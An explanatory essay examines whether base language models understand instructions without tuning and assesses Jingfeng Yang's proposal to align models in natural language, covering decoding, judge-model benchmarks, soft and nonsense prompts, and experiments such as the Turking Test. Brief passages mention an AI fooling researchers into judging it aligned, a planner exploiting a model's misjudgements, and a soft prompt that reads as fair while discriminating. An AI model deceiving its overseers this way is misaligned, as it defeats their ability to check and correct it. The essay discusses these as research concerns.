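# Aligning Language Models in Natural Language, and Whether Base Models Understand Instructions Without Instruction Tuning

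## What a base model does with a request

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Developers turn one into a chat assistant in two broad steps. In pretraining, they train the model to predict a very large body of text, mostly from the web. In post-training, they train it further to answer questions and carry out requests. A *base model* is the model between those steps. It has learned to predict text, but nobody has yet deliberately trained it to be an assistant.

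Alignment here means getting a model to do what people want. Developers mostly work on this in post-training. One suggestion is to do as much of it as possible by telling a base model what people want in ordinary language, on the grounds that the model learned from ordinary language. Whether that could work depends on how well a base model already understands instructions. A base model often responds to a request without carrying it out, but this is weaker evidence of poor understanding than it first appears.

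### From text predictor to assistant

Language models work in tokens, which are mostly whole words or parts of words. Given some text, the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. In an example from *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide to language models for researchers, a model given "The study found that" might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", and smaller probabilities to thousands of other tokens. During pretraining, an algorithm compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the model's weights (its billions of adjustable numbers) to make that token slightly more likely. To generate text, software picks a token from the distribution, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. Nothing in this process marks which text is a request and which is material to work with.

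The *prompt* is the text that the loop starts from. It doesn't change the model's weights, but it can greatly change the output. If the prompt has three English words, each followed by its French translation, and then a fourth English word, the most likely continuation is French. This is *in-context learning*, in which the model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without further training.

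*Instruction tuning* changes the model's weights. Developers collect instructions, pair each with a good response, and train the model on the pairs. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, write the objective as minimising the average of −log p(response | instruction), which means raising the probability of each response given its instruction. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but only in the response.

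*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* usually comes next. People rank several responses to the same prompt, and developers train a second network (the reward model) to predict those rankings. The developers then adjust the language model to make responses with a high predicted rating more probable.

Both kinds of training normally use a *chat template*, a fixed layout with a marker that opens the user's turn, the instruction, a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the response. Tuning exposes a model to these markers thousands of times, but they were unfamiliar strings to a base model, at least until developers began mixing instruction data into pretraining.

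### Four ways to continue

Suppose a base model is given only the prompt "Give me a recipe for tiramisu". Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, list four things that base models typically do with a query: repeat it, invent more questions, add context around it, or answer it in a way that people don't like. All four fail as assistance, but they are mostly pretty good guesses about how a web page continues. The pages imagined below are only illustrations.

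- Repeating the request makes sense because web pages repeat themselves. A forum prints a thread's title at the top, again above the first post, and again in every reply that quotes it.
- Adding requests makes sense because a bare imperative, with nobody around to say it, looks like an item in a list. It could come from a phrasebook, or from a page of sample commands for a kitchen gadget. Hewitt and colleagues, from whom the tiramisu request comes, give "Give me a recipe for cake" as the typical unwanted continuation.
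- Surrounding text makes sense because the person who asked may not have finished. On a cooking forum the next sentence is probably theirs too: the guests arrive on Saturday, and one of them can't have raw egg.
- A bad answer makes sense because the web is full of them. "My grandmother's is the best, but she won't give it to anyone" is a perfectly likely reply, and no use to anybody who wants tiramisu.

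When a base model answers a request badly, it may be accurately imitating an unhelpful writer, or it may simply be weak, and the output alone often doesn't settle which. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from LLaMA-13B, a base model. The first prompt was a multiple-choice question about what happens when the Federal Reserve buys bonds, with an instruction to output only the answer. The model instead wrote a sentence saying, in effect, that the Fed does this to increase the money supply, which is right in substance but ignores the instruction. The follow-up prompt requested three examples of how this affects daily life. The model produced a numbered list in which the first item was "Increasing the money supply" and the other two repeated this and mentioned a lower discount rate. No economics page reads like that,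 so imitation of the web can't be the whole explanation. The request still affected the output, since the list had three items, as requested.

### The same words in a transcript

Suppose instead that the prompt opens with a line introducing a transcript in which a pastry chef answers readers' questions. A reader's question about pancakes follows, then a complete pancake recipe. The tiramisu request comes next, under the label "Question", and the prompt ends with the label "Answer".

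The weights and the request are the same as before, but the continuations that were sensible for a bare line are now poor predictions. The chef answered the pancake question without repeating it, so repeating the tiramisu question would break the pattern. The reader's turn is over, so more about Saturday's guests would be out of place, and another question would leave this one unanswered. The pancake recipe also shows how full an answer should be. The most likely continuation is now a recipe for tiramisu.

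Even the worked example is optional. Lin and colleagues report that a simple Markdown-style template around the instruction, with no examples, consistently draws answers from base models. Their rationale is that the markers signal where a response should begin and end. (Their fuller prompt, URIAL, adds a description of the assistant and a few polished examples.)

Even when the request appears in a transcript of readers' questions and a chef's replies, the model still continues past the answer. After the tiramisu recipe, the natural continuation is the next reader's question, so the model will generate that too, followed by the chef's reply, unless something stops it.

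### Choosing tokens, and knowing when to stop

A model stops when it produces the *end-of-sequence token*, a special token that makes the software end the loop. Barolo explains that developers append this token to every training text in pretraining. A base model therefore learns where documents end, which can be well after the answer. A recipe page, for example, continues after the recipe with comments and links to other desserts. In instruction tuning, the token comes straight after each response, so a tuned model learns to stop there. People can get a similar effect with a base model by having the software halt at a chosen string, such as the label that opens the next question.

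The other settings control how the software picks a token from the distribution. *Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable one. The software can instead sample, usually with a *temperature* τ, which raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one. If one token is twice as probable as another, a temperature of 0.5 makes it four times as probable, and a temperature of 2 makes it about 1.4 times as probable. As τ approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

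Lin and colleagues decode greedily so that others can reproduce their results. Hewitt and colleagues also do so because greedy output shows whether following the instruction is, token by token, the *most likely* thing for the model to do. This test is demanding, because a base model can fail it while still putting a good deal of probability on doing what the instruction asks. Suppose (with invented numbers) that after the bare tiramisu request a model puts 30% on starting another request and spreads the other 70% over dozens of ways to begin an answer, none with more than 5%. Sampling would then produce the start of an answer most of the time, but greedy decoding never would.

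Greedy decoding also tends to produce repetitive text, and once a phrase has occurred twice, a third occurrence can easily become the most likely continuation. A *repetition penalty* counteracts this by lowering the score of tokens that have already appeared. In the version that Hewitt and colleagues wrote by hand for one experiment, every token already in the response loses 1.5 points, which cuts its odds against an unused token to about 22% of what they were. They paired it with a rule that favors stopping more as the response gets longer, by adding 0.06 points to the end-of-sequence token's score for each token so far. This multiplies that token's odds by about 20 after 50 tokens and by about 400 after 100.

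### How researchers score the answers

A request for a tiramisu recipe has no single correct answer to check a response against. Researchers used to pay people to compare responses, but that is slow and expensive, so much of the evidence on base models now comes from tests in which a strong language model judges the responses. Two such tests are used repeatedly.

MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues introduced, has 80 questions in eight categories, including writing, maths and roleplay. Each question has two turns. One question first asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 rates each turn from 1 to 10 for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and level of detail, and the model's score is the average of the 160 ratings.

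| Model | Training as an assistant | MMLU, a test of knowledge (%) | MT-Bench (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | none | 35.2 | 2.74 |
| LLaMA-13B | none | 47.0 | 2.61 |
| Vicuna-7B (selected data) | about 3,000 conversations | 37.3 | 5.95 |
| GPT-4 | full post-training | 86.4 | 8.99 |

In these figures, all from Zheng and colleagues, the larger base model does much better than the smaller one on MMLU but slightly worse on MT-Bench. Vicuna-7B, which is LLaMA-7B briefly fine-tuned on conversations, scores more than twice as high as LLaMA-7B on MT-Bench and about the same on MMLU. A low MT-Bench score for a base model is therefore weak evidence about what the model has learned.

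*AlpacaEval* compares two models. Both respond to the same 805 instructions, and for each instruction the judge outputs a probability that the first model's response is better. The average of these probabilities, times 100, is the *win rate*. A model compared with itself gets 50%, so 50% means "as good as the opponent". The win rate depends heavily on the opponent. On the public leaderboard the opponent was GPT-4 Turbo, and Claude 3 Opus, a leading model of early 2024, won only 29% against it before any correction for length. Hewitt and colleagues instead compare each model with an instruction-tuned version of the same base model. Against that opponent, Llama-2-7B without any tuning wins 2.4%. They find that typical base-model output scores in the low single digits, and that reasonable responses score above roughly 10%.

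Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4, acting as judge, agreed with human experts on 85% of the votes where neither declared a tie, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. Agreement was about 70% for closely matched models and rose to nearly 100% when one model was much stronger. This supports trusting GPT-4 to compare a base model with a polished assistant, but less so to compare two methods that finish a few points apart.

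Length is the best-known bias. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked GPT-4 Turbo to be either concise or as detailed as possible, and its win rate against its own ordinary answers went from 22.9% to 64.3%. They correct for this with a regression that predicts the judge's verdict from which models are competing, how difficult the instruction is, and how much the two responses differ in length. Setting the length term to zero estimates the verdict at equal length. With this correction, the same manipulation moved the win rate only between 41.9% and 51.6%. The corrected ranking also tracks human votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models, more closely (a correlation of 0.98, up from 0.94). Length can still affect the corrected figure. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) describes a model whose length-controlled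 win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the length requested. Hewitt and colleagues use the length-controlled figure, so brevity alone is unlikely to account for the 2.4%.

Style is harder to correct for. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that four of five judge models picked Markdown formatting over plain prose 73% to 97% of the time, while human annotators did so 57% of the time. The human figure rests on two people and 30 pairs, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Judges have become less sensitive to the order of the answers. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) found that this year's language-model judges hardly ever change their verdict when the two answers swap places, whereas GPT-4 in 2023 was consistent in only 65% of such tests on near-identical answers. But the base-model scores above come from versions of GPT-4, and Lin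 and colleagues suspected that judges of that generation favored longer and politer responses. That would put a base model's plain answer at a disadvantage even when it does what the instruction asked, and a method that merely adds bullet points and a friendly opening could raise the score without improving instruction following.

A good part of the base model's apparent failure to follow instructions comes from repeating itself and not stopping cleanly. Hewitt and colleagues raised Llama-2-7B's score from 2.4% to 24.4% without training it, using the two hand-written rules described above and a third that shifts the probabilities of 15 words. Removing the repetition penalty lowered the score to 14.3%, and removing the rule about stopping lowered it to 10.4%.

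## The proposal to align base models in natural language

Hewitt and colleagues' hand-written rules raised Llama-2-7B's win rate tenfold without changing its weights. If that much of an assistant's behavior is available without training, developers might do well to leave the weights mostly alone and concentrate on what they tell the model. Jingfeng Yang's *Capability or Alignment?* (2024) argues for a similar approach. Yang began the essay in December 2023, finished it on 14 February 2024, and posted it on his own site and on LessWrong, a forum with a lot of discussion of AI alignment. It is an opinion piece that grew out of his Twitter posts and has no experiments of its own. He invites correction from anyone with more solid evidence.

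### Yang's definitions, and a concession

Yang borrows his definition of alignment from earlier work on reward modeling, which defines it as getting agents to behave in accordance with the user's intentions. Some intentions are explicit in the instruction, and others are implicit. For example, users who ask for a tiramisu recipe don't want it to contain insults, but they rarely say so. Implicit intentions are numerous and often vague, and different people's intentions can conflict. Alignment in this sense is a goal, which developers can pursue by choosing pretraining data, by prompting or by fine-tuning.

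He defines capability less exactly. His examples are world knowledge, reasoning, coding and command of several languages, all of which grow with the size of the model and its training data. He sees an alignment problem when a model has a capability but doesn't express it, for instance when it could answer a question correctly but doesn't. He admits that there is no agreed boundary between alignment and capability, and that it's hard to test for a capability that a model isn't showing.

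Suppose a tuned model answers a question that its base model fumbled. Yang can argue that tuning brought out what the base model already knew, while a critic can argue that tuning taught it the answer. Settling this requires separate evidence of what the base model could already do. Such evidence exists for Vicuna-7B, whose knowledge score hardly changed while its MT-Bench score doubled, but many abilities have no such convenient evidence.

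Yang recommends speaking to base models in natural language, but he thinks they mostly aren't very good at following instructions. He writes that instruction following, if it counts as alignment with explicit intentions, probably develops mainly through fine-tuning. The knowledge and reasoning that a model uses to follow an instruction still come from the base model, and fine-tuning maps instructions onto those abilities. Without fine-tuning, he thinks, developers probably need in-context learning to do that mapping. He also expects instruction following to improve as base models get larger.

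His practical advice takes the form of three principles:

- Alignment depends on a strong base model, because all it does is bring out the model's abilities in the right direction.
- Alignment should preserve as much of the base model's general ability as possible. Prompting does this best, since it leaves the weights untouched. Yang expects alignment to need less and less training as base models improve.
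- Developers who do train the model should use diverse examples, which cover many kinds of request and keep them in balance. He doubts that 1,000 examples are enough, and worries that a set much larger than 52,000 would be hard to balance.

In a passage on why pretraining works so well, Yang suggests that a model learns about the world through language, much as people do, so developers should treat it as if they were communicating with a person and reshaping them. He advises them to "align the base model in the natural language space as much as possible" because, he says, the model will understand and digest that better. He does not test this claim directly, although his advice depends on it.

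### The argument in steps

Yang doesn't set out his case as a formal argument, but it needs roughly these steps:

1. A model gets its abilities from pretraining on text.
2. Heavy tuning damages those abilities.
3. A model handles input best when the input resembles its pretraining text.
4. So developers should convey their aims in words, and any changes they make to the weights should be light and based on diverse examples.

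Step 4 could mean that developers use only prompts, or that they may also tune the model. Yang holds the second view. He calls fine-tuning probably the most effective alignment method so far, and he defends reinforcement learning from human feedback at length. He comes closest to the prompts-only view when he discusses agents (systems in which a language model plans and uses tools), which he says should mainly run on prompts, with the tools described in ordinary language or as code.

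My main worry about the weak reading would be that it excludes so little, if it weren't for two specific prohibitions in the essay.

Instruction-tuning data is already ordinary text, so nearly every developer could claim to be following the advice to align models in natural language. Yang does rule out extensive training on one narrow task, and training on examples that contradict what the model already knows, even when the examples are true. The strong reading of his advice rules out far more, but his own concession about instruction following counts against that reading.

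### Where abilities come from, and what tuning damages

The best evidence for step 1 is how little data it takes to turn a base model into a passable chatbot. Yang cites Alpaca, which needed 52,000 instructions, and LIMA, which needed 1,000, both tiny amounts compared with a pretraining corpus. But a model that had already been through post-training wrote Alpaca's responses, so the data carried over some of that model's training. Yang therefore considers Self-Instruct stronger evidence, because a base model wrote both the instructions and the responses.

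Another of Yang's arguments is weaker. When developers train models of different sizes against the same reward model, the larger ones stay ahead by a nearly constant margin, and Yang concludes that pretraining fixes the difference in ability. He may be right, but the margin would also stay constant if reinforcement learning added the same amount to every model. The margin is therefore evidence about the gap between the models, but it shows very little about where the rest of their ability came from.

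Some behavior that looks like a product of post-training does turn up earlier. *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that base models already refuse some harmful requests. In chat models, a single direction in the internal activations can switch refusals on or off, and in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B the same direction carries over to the base model. So fine-tuning doesn't build refusal from scratch, at least in these models. (It's less clear that ordinary web text built it, since recent pretraining data can include chatbot transcripts.)

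Step 1 therefore seems mostly right for knowledge and plausible for much else, though how much post-training adds has to be measured. Yang accepts that post-training improves some abilities, many of them only marginally, and he wrote before developers began training reasoning models with long runs of reinforcement learning.

For step 2, Yang observes that alignment training usually makes a model slightly worse at predicting its pretraining text. He links this to the idea that intelligence is a kind of compression: a model that predicts text better can encode it in fewer bits, so a model that predicts worse may have lost some general ability. But some of this loss is intended. An assistant should stop after the tiramisu recipe, for example, even though stopping there makes it worse at predicting web pages.

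By contrast, *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that the "alignment tax", the performance developers give up to make a model aligned, has been negative for nearly all frontier models, with GPT-4 far more useful than its base model. Yang could accept this, because training can make a model more useful by bringing out abilities it already had. Still, it shows that heavy tuning can be worthwhile. The damage Yang describes most convincingly comes from narrow tuning, where a model overfits to too many similar examples. That supports his advice about diversity better than it supports keeping the changes small.

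Step 2 also doesn't support prompting in words over other methods that leave the weights unchanged. The case for language in particular depends on step 3.

### What "natural language space" could mean

Yang uses the phrase without defining it, and it could mean at least three things.

"Natural language" could mean discrete words, as opposed to vectors. Before a model processes a token, it converts the token into an *embedding*, a vector of perhaps a thousand numbers. Each token in the vocabulary has one fixed embedding, but the space of possible vectors is continuous, and almost all of them correspond to no token. Developers can feed these vectors to the model too.

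It could mean the kind of text that was common in pretraining, such as a transcript of a chef answering readers' questions. A random string of dictionary words wouldn't qualify, even though each word is familiar.

Or it could mean that the prompt works because of what it says, and a person who read it could tell what the developer wanted.

Researchers have found prompts that have some of the three properties but not others. An ordinary request has all three, so they are easy to confuse.

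### Soft prompts

A *soft prompt* is a short sequence of vectors placed in front of the input. Training adjusts these vectors, but not the model's weights, until the model does well on some task. The trained vectors aren't words, but people have tried to read them by replacing each one with the token whose embedding is nearest.

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed how badly this can go. They set out to find soft prompts that would do one task while reading as a text of their choice. To do so, they minimised

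ℓ(p) + γ · dist(p, t)

where ℓ(p) is the model's error on the task with soft prompt p, and dist(p, t) is the squared distance between p and the embeddings of the chosen text t, divided by the prompt's length. The constant γ, usually 0.01, sets how much the resemblance counts. They used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, five classification tasks, and 62 texts that had nothing to do with those tasks. About half the texts were instructions for other tasks, and the rest were random sentences from a pretraining corpus.

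On average, the soft prompts lost about 2% or less of their accuracy and read almost exactly like the chosen text, with a word overlap of at least 94% on four of the five tasks and 86% on the fifth. One prompt that read as C++ code for keeping a number within limits sorted movie reviews into five grades with 50.5% accuracy, about the same as unconstrained soft prompts. Prompts that read as a *correct* description of the task did no better than prompts that read as irrelevant text. The effect grew with model size. On one task, the loss in accuracy fell from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest.

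Khashabi and colleagues offer a partly geometric explanation. Each token's embedding is surrounded by a region of vectors that are closer to it than to any other token's embedding, so infinitely many soft prompts translate into the same sentence. These vectors also enter the model before its first layer, and every later layer can amplify small differences between them. A soft prompt can therefore do something entirely different from what the sentence it translates into describes.

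This shows that a vector near a word's embedding needn't mean roughly what the word means. It doesn't show that the model ignores the words of a normal prompt, since those vectors are exactly the tokens' embeddings. The first sense of "natural language space" therefore draws a real distinction between prompts made of words and other vectors. Developers also have a practical reason to use words. Khashabi and colleagues raise the case of a soft prompt that could read as a fair-minded instruction for ranking résumés while discriminating against a minority group.

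### Nonsense that works

A prompt made of words isn't necessarily readable or familiar. In *Unnatural language processing*, Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) compared three kinds of prompt on two base models from the OPT family. The models had to complete facts, such as which continent a place belongs to. People wrote the first kind of prompt, such as "[X] belongs to the continent of [Y]". The AutoPrompt algorithm produced the second kind by searching for five vocabulary tokens that raised accuracy, which yielded prompts such as "[X] Antarctica = sequelsStationrough [Y]". The third kind was a soft prompt of five vectors.

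| Prompt | Accuracy, OPT-350m (%) | Accuracy, OPT-1.3b (%) | Perplexity, OPT-1.3b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 29.5 | 28.8 | 400 |
| Nonsense tokens | 43.4 | 46.1 | 30,300 |
| Soft prompt | 54.9 | 58.0 | not measured |

*Perplexity* measures how unexpected a text is to the model. A value of 400 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 400 equally likely tokens. OPT's vocabulary has 50,265 tokens, so the nonsense prompts were nearly as unexpected as they would be to a model that treated every token as equally likely. They still performed much better than the sentences.

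Taken literally, step 3 is false, because the most familiar input doesn't always get the best results, even from a base model. But the comparison favored the search algorithms, which had 1,000 examples per relation to learn from, while the people who wrote the sentences weren't fitting them to this model. A nonsense prompt that contains "Antarctica" may also work partly by making a common answer more likely, which isn't much like conveying a question. Handwritten prompts for OPT-1.3b also varied widely around their average, from about 10% to 78% accuracy with the extremes left out.

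There is a more modest version of step 3 that survives. Kervadec and colleagues cite earlier work which found that, among handwritten prompts, the more predictable ones tend to do better. So familiarity is a reasonable guide for choosing between two sentences that a person might write. It stops being a guide once an algorithm is free to search outside ordinary language. (Other work that they cite found that forcing machine-made prompts to look more like language made them worse.)

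The model also seems to process the two kinds of input differently. Kervadec and colleagues measured the overlap between the units that different prompts activate inside the network. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap was between 33 and 66 for prompts of the same kind, and between 13 and 26 for prompts of different kinds. They tentatively suggest that only natural language engages a genuinely linguistic circuit. If so, Yang's idea that a model "digests" ordinary language in a special way may be partly correct, even though that way isn't always the most accurate.

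### Meaning without familiar text

AutoPrompt's strings work even though people can't understand them. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked for strings that appear just as garbled but preserve the content of a particular sentence. Their algorithm starts with the sentence, shuffles its words and inserts exclamation marks. It then swaps tokens one at a time, keeping the changes that make two chat models more likely to reconstruct the original sentence.

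One of the sentences is about a girl who collected seven starfish with five arms each and one seastar with fourteen. The garbled version has the numbers and most of the important words, but they are out of order and mixed with scraps of code and German. To count the arms, a model has to match each number to what it counts.

Five chat models that were not used in the search answered 54% of such arithmetic questions correctly from the garbled text, compared with 88% from the original and 27% from text that was only shuffled and padded. The shuffled-text score shows how far a model can get by picking out keywords. The models scored about twice as high on the garbled text from the search, so that text conveys more than an unordered set of words.

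Base models could also answer the garbled questions, though less well. Given eight worked examples in ordinary language to show the format, Mistral-7B scored 38% on the garbled questions and 71% on the originals, while Llama-3-8B scored 42% and 87%. Duan and colleagues conclude that pretrained models can inherently understand these strings without alignment. I'm more cautious, because the models kept about half of their accuracy, and without their scores on shuffled text we can't tell how much of that comes from keywords.

 

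Either way, accuracy drops by half when the text is unfamiliar, even though the content is the same. This supports step 3 better than anything in Yang's essay.

Duan and colleagues also trained base models on garbled instructions. They took LIMA's 1,000 examples, had GPT-4 shorten the instructions, garbled the shortened versions, and left the responses in plain English. Against models trained on the readable versions, the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates were 49.8% for Llama-3-8B, 47.1% for Gemma-2-9B and 52.2% for Llama-3-70B. Models also learn a lot from responses with no instructions attached, so these near-even results may mean that the instructions didn't matter very much, rather than that the garbled ones taught as much as the readable ones.

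For a narrow task with plenty of scored examples, a search will often find something more effective than words. But words can convey an aim before anyone has collected examples of it, in a form that other people can read and dispute. AutoPrompt and soft prompts need a set of right answers to optimise against, and Duan and colleagues' search needs a sentence to start from. Someone who wants an assistant to be frank but not cruel with patients has no such set of answers, yet can still state the aim.

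### Can a short command carry enough information?

Telling a model what we want might not be enough. This worry is central to *Natural language alignment*, a 2023 LessWrong post that is more ambitious than Yang's essay. Yang mostly wants to protect a base model's abilities while turning it into a good assistant. The earlier post is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad, roughly human-level ability or better. It proposes giving such a system a collection of alignment research and a simple command to be aligned in the sense the researchers were trying to describe. Starting from this command, the system would work out a safe notion of social value and refine it. According to the post, the closest existing work is training on feedback from AI models guided by written principles.

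The post reports that almost every conventional AI safety researcher its author spoke to doubted that such a command could contain enough information to align an AGI, because human values are complicated and the command is a couple of sentences long.

The reply is that a command doesn't have to contain all the information needed to carry it out, because the model already has most of it. The command "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" doesn't need to mention mascarpone for a competent answer to include it. Picking out one item from N equally likely candidates takes log₂ N bits, so if a model distinguishes a million concepts, about 20 bits are enough to select one. Claude Shannon estimated that English carries very roughly one bit per letter, so a sentence of sixty letters carries about 60 bits, which is more than enough. Explaining the concept from scratch to a reader who had never met it could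 take millions of bits.

This is a good answer to the objection as stated, but it depends on the model having the right concept. Selecting a concept takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model assigns to it before reading the command. If the model lacks the concept, p is zero and no command is long enough to select it. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* describes an extreme case in which a powerful AI's internal concepts are so alien that nobody can faithfully translate human concepts into them. A model trained on human text seems less likely to develop such alien concepts than other kinds of AI, though that is a guess about future systems.

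The command also has to specify the right concept rather than a similar one. "Aligned in the sense these researchers meant" and "likely to strike these researchers as aligned" describe the same systems on nearly every page of the research, but a system that can fool the researchers could fit the second description and not the first. A longer command helps only if somebody has thought of the difference. *Natural Categories Update* makes a related point about an AI that makes paperclips. Language models have made it easier to point an AI at a concept such as paperclips, but that doesn't mean it's easy to tell the AI not to do anything stupid in the process that its owner wouldn't approve of.

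Herd (2024) proposes in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* that developers make following instructions the AGI's central goal. The AGI would work out what people mean and check with them, so developers wouldn't have to specify human values precisely in advance. If the system roughly understands what "tell the truth" means and roughly tries to do it, people can question, correct and retrain it. Herd adds that the system must get smarter slowly enough for this to work.

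All these replies concern whether a system understands the command. A system could understand it fully and still have no motivation to follow it, which is a separate problem.

### Two comments on the 2023 post

The two comments on *Natural language alignment* disagree about how much to expect from the proposal. The first commenter is enthusiastic, and writes that newcomers to AI safety have always suggested just telling an AI what you want, and that researchers got used to dismissing the idea long before language models could make sense of such a request. By 2023, agents such as AutoGPT were pursuing goals stated in English. The commenter thinks natural language generalizes rather well, certainly better than behavior that developers train in and hope will carry over to new situations. If an agent also does much of its thinking in words, people can read that thinking.

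Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini defend a similar view in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. They argue that agents built around a language model store their goals in human-readable form and act as though they had beliefs and desires, so ordinary psychology can predict much of their behavior.

Even the enthusiast expects this proposal to produce only mediocre initial alignment. It wouldn't keep an agent's goals stable as the agent changed, or stop bad or foolish people from running their own agents. The meanings of words also change. The commenter predicts that an AGI told to help humans flourish will eventually decide that some AIs count as "human" for moral purposes.

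The second commenter worries about developers connecting a language model to components that plan and act. If a planner searches for actions that the language model describes as good, it may find actions that the model misjudges. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it is optimised for. AutoPrompt shows the problem on a small scale. Its search for tokens that would make a language model give the right answers produced the string "sequelsStationrough".

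## What it means for a model to understand an instruction

Yang thinks that base models understand ordinary language well but learn to follow instructions mostly through fine-tuning. These views are consistent only if understanding an instruction is different from following it. It is different, and the distinction matters because most of the evidence that base models don't understand instructions comes from the text they generate.

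### Recognising, following and adopting

Suppose a user writes, "Give me a recipe for tiramisu without raw egg. One of my guests is pregnant."

A model *recognises* this instruction if it can tell which responses fit it. For example, it can tell that an egg-free tiramisu fits better than a classic one or a lemon cake. It *follows* the instruction if it produces a response that fits. It *adopts* the instruction if it also serves the aim behind it, here the guest's safety, in ways the user didn't mention. Many tiramisu recipes contain rum or Marsala, so a model that leaves out the egg but keeps the alcohol follows the instruction without adopting it.

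A model can also recognise an instruction without following it. Suppose a base model continues a bare request for a tiramisu recipe with a request for a cake recipe. The same model may still give a tiramisu recipe a higher probability than a cake recipe, which would show that it recognises the instruction. But greedy decoding will produce the tiramisu recipe only if it is also more probable than every continuation that isn't an answer, including the request for a cake recipe.

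People often understand an instruction without acting on it. A diner who hears the chef shout "Two tiramisu for table six!" understands the order but keeps eating, because it was meant for the pastry cook. A base model given a bare request is in a similar position, because nothing in the prompt establishes that the next words are a reply. The diner's understanding is easier to check, though, because anyone can ask the diner what the chef ordered. A question to a base model is more text to continue, and the model may continue it with another question.

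A model can give a right answer without recognising the instruction. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) put a question about grammar between two sentences. One model mostly answered as though it had been asked whether the first sentence implied the second, and those answers counted as correct because the researchers were scoring implication. AutoPrompt's garbled strings also get right answers. The simpler explanation is that some right answers don't depend on an instruction, though *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) takes this as a sign that language models understand instructions in a vastly different way from people.

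### What would count as evidence

The most direct evidence that a model recognizes instructions is that, under each of two instructions, it assigns a higher probability to the response that fits than to the one that doesn't. Testing only one instruction isn't enough, because a model may favor a tiramisu recipe over a lemon cake recipe just because tiramisu recipes are more common on the web. The method already works for reading comprehension. According to *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025), Llama-2-70b got every item right when researchers compared the log probabilities of target and non-target responses.

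To show that a model follows instructions, a test has to change only the instruction and find that the response changes in the right way. A failure to follow is harder to interpret. It suggests poor understanding only if the model can be made to do the task in some other way and the prompt makes an answer the natural continuation. Otherwise the model may lack the skill, or it may understand the instruction but continue the text without answering.

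Adopting is visible only in cases the instruction doesn't cover, ideally ones like the rum case, where a response can follow the wording but defeat the aim. None of the early tests measured this.

"Base models do not understand instructions" could therefore mean that they can't tell a fitting response from an unfitting one, that they usually don't produce the fitting one, or that they don't stick to the aim behind the instruction. If they can't tell responses apart, Yang's proposal has a serious problem, because the model would contain nothing for words to select. If they can but usually don't produce the fitting response, a better prompt or a little training might be enough.

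Researchers often switch between these claims without saying so. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) says that instruction tuning improves a model's understanding of user instructions, and that models without it tend to be unable to solve complex tasks directly. The second statement is about what models produce, and an untuned model could fail to produce the right response but still recognise it.

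### Tasks that the models never attempted

*The Turking Test* (Efrat and Levy, 2020) gave GPT-2, a base model with 1.5 billion parameters, instructions that most adults could carry out. Some came from the guidelines for "turkers", people who do small paid tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

| Instruction | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Write the nth word of a sentence | 2.0 |
| Write the nth character of a sentence | 1.3 |
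| List all the nouns in a sentence | 9.0 |
| List the nouns that meet a condition, such as being plural | 3.5 |
| Write questions about the highlights of a news story | 4.2 |
| Write questions that a Wikipedia paragraph answers | 0.2 |
| Write a true, a possible and a false caption for a photo | 0.4 |

The grading was generous, since an output passed if it began with a correct answer, even after an introductory phrase, and regardless of what followed. Efrat and Levy also reworded the instructions to suit GPT-2 and reported whichever decoding method did better. Even so, a program that always wrote "the" would have scored 6.4% at finding the nth word, which is higher than GPT-2's score.

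Many of GPT-2's outputs failed to respond to the instruction. The model repeated its input in 46% of the nth-word outputs and 59% of the nth-character ones. It added more highlights to the news story in 24% of cases, and more instructions to the caption task in 19%. A bare request for tiramisu gets the same sorts of continuation.

Other errors are harder to excuse. The news instructions ruled out "why" questions and most "how" questions, yet 49% of the outputs contained at least one. In those cases GPT-2 was writing questions, so it had picked up the task but not the restriction. This is a real failure to follow. Whether GPT-2 also failed to recognise the restriction is unknown, because Efrat and Levy graded only what it wrote. They also didn't check whether it could find a fourth word when examples, rather than an instruction, showed it the task. (Finding the nth character is an especially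 unfair test of understanding, since the model reads tokens rather than letters.)

A few months later, Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, compared ways of getting GPT-3 to translate French into English. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Babbage and Curie are two smaller versions of GPT-3.

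| Prompt | Solved examples | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's original format | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's original format | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| The labels "French:" and "English:" | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| The labels "French:" and "English:" | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| A line about a "masterful French translator" | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

In OpenAI's format, ten examples raised the scores by about nine points. But with the two labels, the models did about as well without any examples. They could already translate, and the examples in OpenAI's format had mostly shown that a translation should come next. Without examples in that format, the models often wrote another French sentence instead, or a row of underscores like the blank in a student exercise.

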